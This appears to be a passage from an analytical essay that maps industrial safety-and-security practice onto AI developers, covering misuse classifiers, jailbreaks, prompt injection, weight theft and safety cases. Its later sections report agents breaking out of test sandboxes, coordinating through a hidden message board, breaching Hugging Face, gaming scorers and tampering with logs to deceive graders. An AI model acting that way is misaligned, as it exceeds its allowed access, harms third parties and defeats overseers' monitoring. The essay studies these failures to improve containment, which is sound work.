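The paper recommends managing safety and security risks in one framework. Red teams (people who attack a system to test it) would look for both safety failures and security vulnerabilities, monitoring would cover both, and teams would include engineers, lawyers and social scientists. But safety and security would remain separate disciplines, so the proposal resembles Johnson and colleagues' synchronisation points more than Cyber LOPA's single sum.

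Regulation now pushes developers in the same direction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the requirements of several laws in one document. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it is the public summary of a "Safety & Security Framework", which has to cover both systemic risks and the cybersecurity of the models. A developer can still analyse the two separately within one document.

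### Mapping the plant onto an AI developer

The main roles correspond roughly like this:

| At the reactor | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The vessel bursts | Somebody uses the model to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack |
| The cooling fails and the plant needs the trip | Somebody makes a harmful request |
| High-pressure trip | Refusal training, misuse classifiers and release decisions |
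| Probability of failure on demand | Share of harmful attempts that succeed |
| Locked room, key switch, filter on the data link | Protection of weights, access and infrastructure |
| Hand-over document | Report on safeguards and security controls |

A misuse classifier is a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's safety policy web page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes plans from October 2024 that arrange such safeguards in four layers. Access controls adapt the safeguards to the expected users. Classifiers filter requests and answers as they pass. Slower classifiers analyse the answers more closely afterwards, and a response team fixes any new jailbreak, which is wording that gets a request past the safeguards.

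Suppose the fast classifiers stop 95% of harmful attempts and the later layers stop 90% of the rest before any harm results. Then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of attempts succeed. As with the reactor's valves, this multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. A disguised request that gets past one classifier may well get past the next. If every request that gets past the fast classifiers also gets past the later layers, 5% of attempts succeed.

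The analogy is loose in several places. For example, a committee makes the release decision before any harmful request arrives, so that decision is closer to a plant manager's choice to start the reactor than to the automatic trip.

More seriously, the trip mostly responds to accidents, whereas a misuse classifier deals with hostile people every day. Even on the strict reading of IEC TR 63069, an AI developer's safety team could leave out of its analysis only the attacks that go around the classifier, such as stealing the weights or tampering with the servers.

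Theft also works differently from sabotage. Stealing the trip's program does not make the vessel burst, and an engineer who finds a raised trip limit can lower it again. But someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the classifier, and detecting the theft an hour later does not recover the weights.

### What the two frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. One of its recommendations concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Developers of these models should make a strong argument that such people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". The argument has to cover both routes, though each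 has its own measures.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates safety and security work more sharply. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas, and lists security controls and safeguards against misuse as distinct requirements.

| Threshold | Safeguards | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Restrict the model or catch misuse quickly; show that jailbreaks are difficult | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
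| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | The same, against well-resourced teams | Probably about RAND SL4 |
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Misuse safeguards before external deployment | Controls meeting the High standard |
| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Misuse safeguards for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Controls meeting the High standard |
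| OpenAI: High, AI self-improvement | None listed | Controls meeting the High standard |

RAND, an American research organisation, has its own scale for protecting model weights, so its SL4 is not level 4 of IEC 62443. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The rows from Anthropic are recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. For the first threshold, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, which combine classifiers, vetted access, red-teaming and security controls. Earlier editions had separate ASL-3 standards for deployment and security, and Anthropic has since moved towards a single argument covering both.

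OpenAI requires security controls during a model's development, but misuse safeguards need only be in place before outsiders can use the model. This order makes sense because someone could steal the model before its release.

OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a threshold by using a version that rarely refuses, so the security requirement depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. In the first edition of the framework, in 2023, OpenAI also matched its security against model theft to the risk before mitigation. These requirements assume that no safeguard works, which is the reverse of the security assumption at the reactor. The assumption is right for a thief who can remove the safeguards.

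*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the sections on safeguards for generally stating no level of assurance. Unlike a SIL, "High standard" has no failure rate attached. OpenAI does say that it sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so it may have numbers internally. Hunter's argument that nobody can estimate attacks well enough would also be a fair reply about jailbreaks, but outsiders still cannot tell how much protection a "High standard" provides.

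The published edition is also out of date on the Critical level, the highest on its scale. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until the company has specified sufficient safeguards and security controls. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level, and said that this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

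### Does either company state its reliance?

The main text of neither framework tells evaluators to assume effective security, as IEC TR 63069 does. Both come close in places, though.

OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report before it deploys a model that has reached a threshold. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur and matches each to the relevant security controls and safeguards. It also gives evidence of how well they work and describes the remaining risk and any notable limitations. This resembles the reactor's hand-over document, except that one group of company leaders reviews both halves together and makes a recommendation. OpenAI says it will review whether the safeguards still suffice if reasonable evidence emerges that one isn't working as expected. The framework does not list changes in security, such as a break-in, that would require such a review.

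OpenAI states this dependence most clearly in its table of thresholds, where it writes that a model that could bypass sandboxing (running it in an isolated environment) or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". An intruder at the workstation could compromise a safety engineer's ability to manage risks at the reactor in much the same way.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that the company relies heavily on security and sandboxing because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended, but that sandboxing alone is not enough. OpenAI's security, unlike the reactor's, therefore has to make up for a safety measure that the company does not fully trust.

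Anthropic has used its safety analysis to decide which attackers its security must resist. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. It reasoned that the threat from biological and similar weapons involved large numbers of people having unguarded models, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. It also reasoned that only a few employees could steal a model. Anthropic published the exclusion and its reasoning, so anyone relying on the standard can see that it does not cover these insiders and can judge the reasoning for themselves. The current policy is much more demanding once AI can automate AI research. A developer should then be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, would get little help in causing a catastrophe.

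The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) puts the security of model weights under the analysis of misaligned models, as one of several "blocking interventions". That analysis also includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic therefore has to argue, as Ladkin wanted, that its list of threats is complete, though only for threats from the model itself, not from thieves.

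### Stolen weights

A small example shows how much the safeguards depend on security. The figures are invented. Suppose people make 10,000 harmful attempts a year and the safeguards stop 99.5% of them, so 50 succeed. There is also a 2% chance each year that somebody steals the weights. To keep the sum simple, assume that the theft happens at the start of the year, that the weights become public, and that every attempt then succeeds:

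0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 49 + 200 = 249

This is the formula for the reactor trip with q = 0.02 and a failure rate of 0.005 in place of 0.0005. The company can now compare investments:

| Attempts stopped | Yearly theft risk | Successes despite safeguards | Successes through theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 2% | 49 | 200 | 249 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| 100% | 2% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
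| 99.5% | 0.2% | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Making the safeguards five times as good removes only 39 of the 249 expected successes, while cutting the theft risk to a tenth removes 179. A safety team that assumed effective security would report 50 expected successes before the safeguards improved and 10 afterwards. Both figures would be correct on that assumption, but the team might conclude that the company had solved most of the problem. Theft causes more than half of the expected successes if the yearly risk of theft is above about 0.5%.

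The company would also never see the average of 249 in any single year. It would count about 50 successes in 49 years out of 50, and 10,000 in the other year. Its records would therefore look reassuring until the theft.

The result depends heavily on what the thief does. If a thief keeps the weights secret and makes 100 attempts, theft adds only 0.02 × 100 = 2 successes, for a total of 52. Better safeguards would then lower the total to 12, while better security would barely change it. A company using this calculation has to decide whether it is worried about a criminal who publishes the weights or a government that keeps them secret. Counting attempts is also only a crude measure of harm, because a hundred attempts by a capable government may do more damage than thousands by amateurs.

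The risk also accumulates over time, because nobody can undo the theft. With a 2% risk every year, the chance that the weights are public by the third year is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, and the expected number of successes in that year is about 635. This probably overstates the extra harm, because people may soon be able to do the same damage without the stolen weights. In AISI's comparison for cyberattacks, downloadable models match a leading closed model after roughly half a year.

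The 2% figure is as hard to justify as any value of q for the reactor, so a release committee should also see the two extremes, which are 50 successes if the weights are secure and 10,000 if they are public.

### Manipulated prompts

A jailbreak is both an attack and a safety failure. Someone deliberately words a request to get past the safeguards, and the model produces what its training should have prevented. Qi and colleagues discuss the debate over whether jailbreaks belong to security or safety. Jailbreaks are a security problem if classified by intention, and a safety problem if classified by harm.

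The rule in IEC TR 63069 is hard for an AI developer to apply because there is no countermeasure in front of the safety function. At the reactor, a filter can block all incoming traffic on the data link because the trip does not need it. An AI company can't block incoming text, because its customers pay for a model that reads it. Anything that sorts harmful text from harmless text is a misuse classifier, which is part of the safety function. Assuming that the countermeasures against jailbreaks work would therefore mean assuming that the safeguards work, when the evaluation is supposed to test whether they do.

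Both companies deal with this by treating jailbreaks as a safety problem. OpenAI lists resistance to jailbreaks among the claims that a safeguard against malicious users has to support, and Anthropic wants a strong case that its restrictions are difficult to circumvent. But the methods for testing these claims come from security. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty, a scheme that software companies have long used to find flaws. It also set a goal of developing an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. Anthropic made the comparison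 itself, so outside confirmation would strengthen the result.

Such tests do not produce a failure rate like that of a valve, because a person who finds a jailbreak can repeat it and post it online, whereas one stuck valve does not cause others to stick. If 10 of 2,000 test attempts get through, the safeguards have stopped 99.5%, and at that rate 50 of the year's 10,000 attempts would succeed. But if 1,000 of those 10,000 attempts use a jailbreak that always works, and the safeguards stop 99.5% of the others, 1,045 succeed.

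The same reasoning tests Anthropic's argument about insiders. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody finds a universal jailbreak, five times the chance of theft in the example. If the company closes it within a month, about 833 attempts succeed in the meantime, so the jailbreak adds 0.10 × 833, or about 83 expected successes, compared with 200 from theft. The jailbreak would have to stay open for about ten weeks to do as much harm. So a universal jailbreak can be more likely than theft and still matter less if the company notices it quickly. Anthropic's conclusion could still hold if it is limited to thefts by insiders, whose share of the 2% may be small.

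Prompt injection fits the industrial pattern better. The attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for an innocent user, such as a web page or an email. A model summarising the user's mail might find an instruction to forward the latest invoices to a stranger. The company can train the model to ignore such instructions, but it can also prevent the model from sending mail without the user's approval. This restriction is a countermeasure between units, like the reactor's second proof of identity, and it works even when the training fails. The safety team could reasonably rely on it once someone had checked that the model has no other way to send a message.

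### Security that hinders safety testing

IEC TR 63069's compatibility principle, that security countermeasures must not impair safety functions, is awkward to apply to AI. People who test a model's safety want a version that doesn't refuse, a description of its safeguards and the company's full assessment of the risks. A thief or a jailbreaker would want the same things, so a security team has good reasons to withhold them.

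If security rules let technicians test a single shut-off valve on the reactor only every two years instead of every year, the valve's contribution to the PFD would double to 0.003. That alone would exceed the trip's limit of 0.002, even though the valve itself was no worse. Less testing of an AI model likewise gives a jailbreak more time to circulate, though the effect is harder to quantify.

Anthropic's 2024 plans include tiered access as a compromise. The company would vet outside partners for trustworthiness and for the benefit of their work, then relax the safeguards for those who pass. It calls the vetting a "compensating control". Tiered access would let safety testers work, but it would also create accounts that reach a less guarded model. Someone who stole a tester's password would get part of what a thief of the weights would get, without breaking into the company. These accounts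 therefore need protection as part of the security environment.

Secrecy also limits who can review risk assessments. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to show its fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The company says some information is both important to the assessment and too sensitive to share widely. Outside reviewers receive a version redacted only for legal reasons, but Anthropic may now give different sections to different reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them.

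Splitting a report means no single leak exposes everything, but it can also hide how the parts are connected. One reviewer might find the safeguards excellent at 99.5%, and another might consider a 2% risk of theft acceptable, but neither would calculate the combined figure of 249. Anthropic could avoid this and keep the split by letting at least one reviewer read the sections on both misuse safeguards and weight security.

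## When the AI system itself is the threat

IEC TR 63069 relies on safety functions playing no part in attacks on them. A reactor trip cannot raise its own limit, the way a dishonest engineer could, or unlock the equipment room. Security specialists can therefore protect the function by keeping attackers away from it, or at least by watching the people who get near it.

An AI model that can write software and use a network may act against the barriers around it. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of other organisations during tests that were supposed to be contained.

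### How the argument becomes circular

Suppose a safety team wants to know whether it can safely run a new model on difficult computer-security tasks. Following the industrial principle, it assumes that the sandbox around the model is effective, and reasons like this:

1. The model can do no harm outside the sandbox, because the sandbox holds.
2. The sandbox holds as long as the model either doesn't try to break out or isn't able to.
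3. Whether the model tries to break out is part of what the team is assessing.

Unless somebody has shown that the model cannot break out, the first step assumes a favourable answer to the third. The security assumption at the reactor can also be false, but its truth does not depend on how well the valves work.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 run out of 100, and the sandbox fails in 1 run out of 1,000. A well-behaved model does not attack the sandbox, so the sandbox may fail only in runs where the model misbehaves. In that case, a misbehaving model gets out of the sandbox in 1 run out of 1,000. An engineer who treats the two events as independent would multiply their rates and expect this once in 100,000 runs, which is too low by a factor of 100.

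### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks with tools such as a command line. In its August technical report, OpenAI explains that it ran the tests without the safeguards of its commercial products to show what the models could do. It relied on isolation instead. Each agent had its own container with no direct internet access and got software packages from an internal server.

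The agents exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet. There they found exposed login credentials and used some to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 workers of its dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased model comparable in scale to the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this. Nobody could therefore have recognised the threat from the model's size alone.

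OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared an unsanctioned message board. According to noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

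OpenAI had therefore assumed two protections, isolation from the internet and isolation between agents. The second matters more than it may seem. Suppose each agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of 1,200 finds it is:

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

Only one or two agents are likely to escape if they are actually isolated from one another, but if they share a message board, the first to escape can tell the others how.

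Both protections had already failed in May. Agents were leaving each other notes on the package server, and by 26 May an internal team had noticed that some had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After the server went down on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later agents were on the internet again. The operators of the Triton plant made a similar mistake when they restarted it after the first shutdown while the intruders were still in the network.

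The agents defeated the isolation, and people at OpenAI had evidence of this weeks before the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's account of the training supports this. The agents that revived the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet route were open. During training, that model sometimes earned rewards for getting results with tools it was not meant to use, and this happened more often as training went on. A gap in a training environment can teach a model to look for more gaps, whereas a gap in the reactor's fence does not make the valves stick.

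The investigators and OpenAI disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, says they had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it. Keeping the solutions out of reach would remove much of the motive if OpenAI is right, but not if Greenblatt is. In both accounts, the agents did not set out to harm Hugging Face.

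### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

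The tests were assumed to be unable to reach real systems, and nobody had checked this well enough to find the misconfiguration. A headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes Claude as having "escaped" testing, which may be too strong. If the set-up allowed access to real systems, the models did not have to defeat a barrier to reach the three organisations, though they still had to break into them. When a model attacks a real company because somebody gave it the wrong address, this shows that it can carry out the attack, but not that it would act against its instructions.

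### The September training run

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited an error in the network settings and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which cites OpenAI's own account. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The response was much faster than in July. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

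This case belongs to both categories because a check of the settings could have found the error before the model did, and a model that kept to its task would not have used it.

| Incident | Protection assumed | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents cannot reach the internet or each other | Agents defeated it, after warnings that did not stop the tests |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Tests cannot touch real organisations | Misconfiguration that nobody had caught |
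| OpenAI, September | Training runs cannot reach the internet | Configuration error that the model exploited |

### Checking the environment

The remedy for a misconfigured test is to verify the environment, which layered separation makes possible. Before each run, the security team can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails. The team can do this without assessing the model, just as someone can check the reactor's firewall without assessing the valves.

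The check has to take place at the start of every run and continue throughout it. OpenAI observes that gaps often appear by accident, through human error or several unrelated changes over days or weeks. The September error, for example, came when OpenAI had already been tightening its research environment for two months. A daily check would leave such a gap open for 12 hours on average, and the July agents developed their cheat in only four hours.

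Such a check shows only that the ordinary route is closed. A skilled attacker inside the sandbox might still be able to open another, so the July incident needs a different remedy.

### The AI system as an insider and as a cause

OpenAI's agents misused legitimate access, which fits the definition of an inside attack in IEC TR 63069 except that the agents are not people. OpenAI had given them a shared password for the package server, and they used it to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw.

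The agents therefore belong in the threat-risk assessment alongside the dishonest engineer, but they differ in ways that affect the countermeasures. The hand-over document for the reactor excluded two engineers acting together, because conspiracies among staff are rare. Excluding agents acting together would have left out the main feature of the July attack. A company that runs hundreds of copies of a model at once also cannot rely on having few insiders.

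OpenAI had partly anticipated the threat, as its network controls were partly meant to stop unauthorised outbound traffic from models. But it did not expect separate runs to coordinate and combine this with unknown flaws and indirect routes. Ladkin's completeness criticism applies here, because a list can contain every individual threat and still omit the combination that succeeds.

The model also belongs in the hazard analysis as a cause of the accident. No model has ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the July tests, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were also more likely to take part. Giving a persistent agent an impossible task therefore creates a demand on the barrier, as the cooling failure does at the reactor.

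Entries for the July tests could look like this:

| | Threat-risk assessment | Hazard and risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A group of agents that share what they learn | An agent tries a forbidden route to finish its task |
| Contributing conditions | Shared password; a server that every agent can write to | Impossible tasks; very long working time |
| Measures | Separate passwords; read-only packages | Remove impossible tasks; limit working time; stop rewarding cheats |

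The right-hand column shows why the safety and security teams should do their analyses together. A security team working alone would strengthen the server but leave the impossible tasks in place. If a safety team assumed that the sandbox was effective, it would only notice that those tasks distort the scores.

### Can the layers stay separate?

There is still a case for keeping the layers. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. One is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, and another is that the control measures around it are strong enough to prevent one. Neither requires the system to be well behaved. The security team assumes that the model will try to break out, just as the reactor's specialists first assume that every attack succeeds. The team then checks whether the model could break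 out. If it couldn't, the safety team can rely on the sandbox without circular reasoning.

This works well for a weak model. A program that can only sort photographs cannot take over a server, however it was trained. For a strong model, somebody has to measure what it can do, and the July evaluation was such a measurement. OpenAI needed the test to learn how capable the model was, but it already needed to know that to choose a strong enough sandbox for the test.

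Choosing a sandbox for a stronger model than the one expected avoids this second circle. OpenAI did this in August, when it required its strictest security for all work involving its Astra models because they *might* have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It kept a significant number of workloads paused until they met that standard. Tests can still miss problems, however. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of another model after failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

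Containment also has to be independent of the model, so that nothing the model does can change it. OpenAI's containment did not meet this requirement in July, when agents created 22 administrator accounts that responders later removed, and gained enough control to open part of the company's infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI has since cut its training clusters off from the live internet and added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. It also built a control room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This control sits in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research task to shut itself down.

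OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. This tests the barriers against the right level of skill, but it brings back some of the circularity, since a model that would exploit a gap might not report it. The company could plant a few gaps and count how many the models report. If the models don't report the planted gaps, the lack of other reports is little evidence that no other gaps exist.

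Monitoring is only partly independent of the model being monitored, because OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that the model writes down as it works and are less reliable if it leaves its plans out. Probes that measure patterns in the model's internal activity reduce this dependence. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test. The monitoring had also worked on 27 June, and the run continued anyway. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts addresses this problem better than a faster alarm would, because responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

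### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September, eight days after the model in training reached the internet, OpenAI proposed to stop treating these matters separately. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that no reinforcement learning run on a frontier model should continue without structured safety documentation. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

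The proposal has three parts, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them:

- **Alignment training.** Developers remove flawed tasks from the training data, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- **Containment.** They attack the sandbox, and every service that the model could touch, using versions of the model saved during the same training run.
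- **Monitoring.** A live system alerts somebody on call and automatically pauses the run before it leads to harm.

Combining the three in one argument does not make them independent, but some of the details would help. OpenAI wants to keep the model's written reasoning hidden from the automatic graders that assign rewards. If graders could penalise bad intentions in that reasoning, training might teach the model to stop writing them down, and the monitors would lose their best evidence. OpenAI also wants agent transcripts kept in storage that nobody can overwrite. This matters because the July agents sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to deceive the automatic graders. Tracking whether a model recognises a test serves a similar purpose, because good behaviour during a test is weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it does not detect one.

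These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. They would not have governed OpenAI's decision, reported the same day, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. That model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without asking permission, so evidence of alignment does not carry over from one version to the next. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought it "miles ahead" of present practice if OpenAI implemented all of it.

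By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. This closes some of the gap. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" examine the decisions, but it is unclear how often they do.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later also proposed that companies should have to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). At the first threshold, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded human understanding.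 If they are right, better alignment training alone cannot break the circle. They leave open how the requirement would be enforced, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its preferred measure of capability.

Outside verification is also METR's main concern. It has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including escapes from tests, fabricated results and actions users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. Its own investigation at OpenAI was narrower. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the notes that agents left in May and the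 alert that staff set aside in June, which are the best evidence that the sandbox had already failed.
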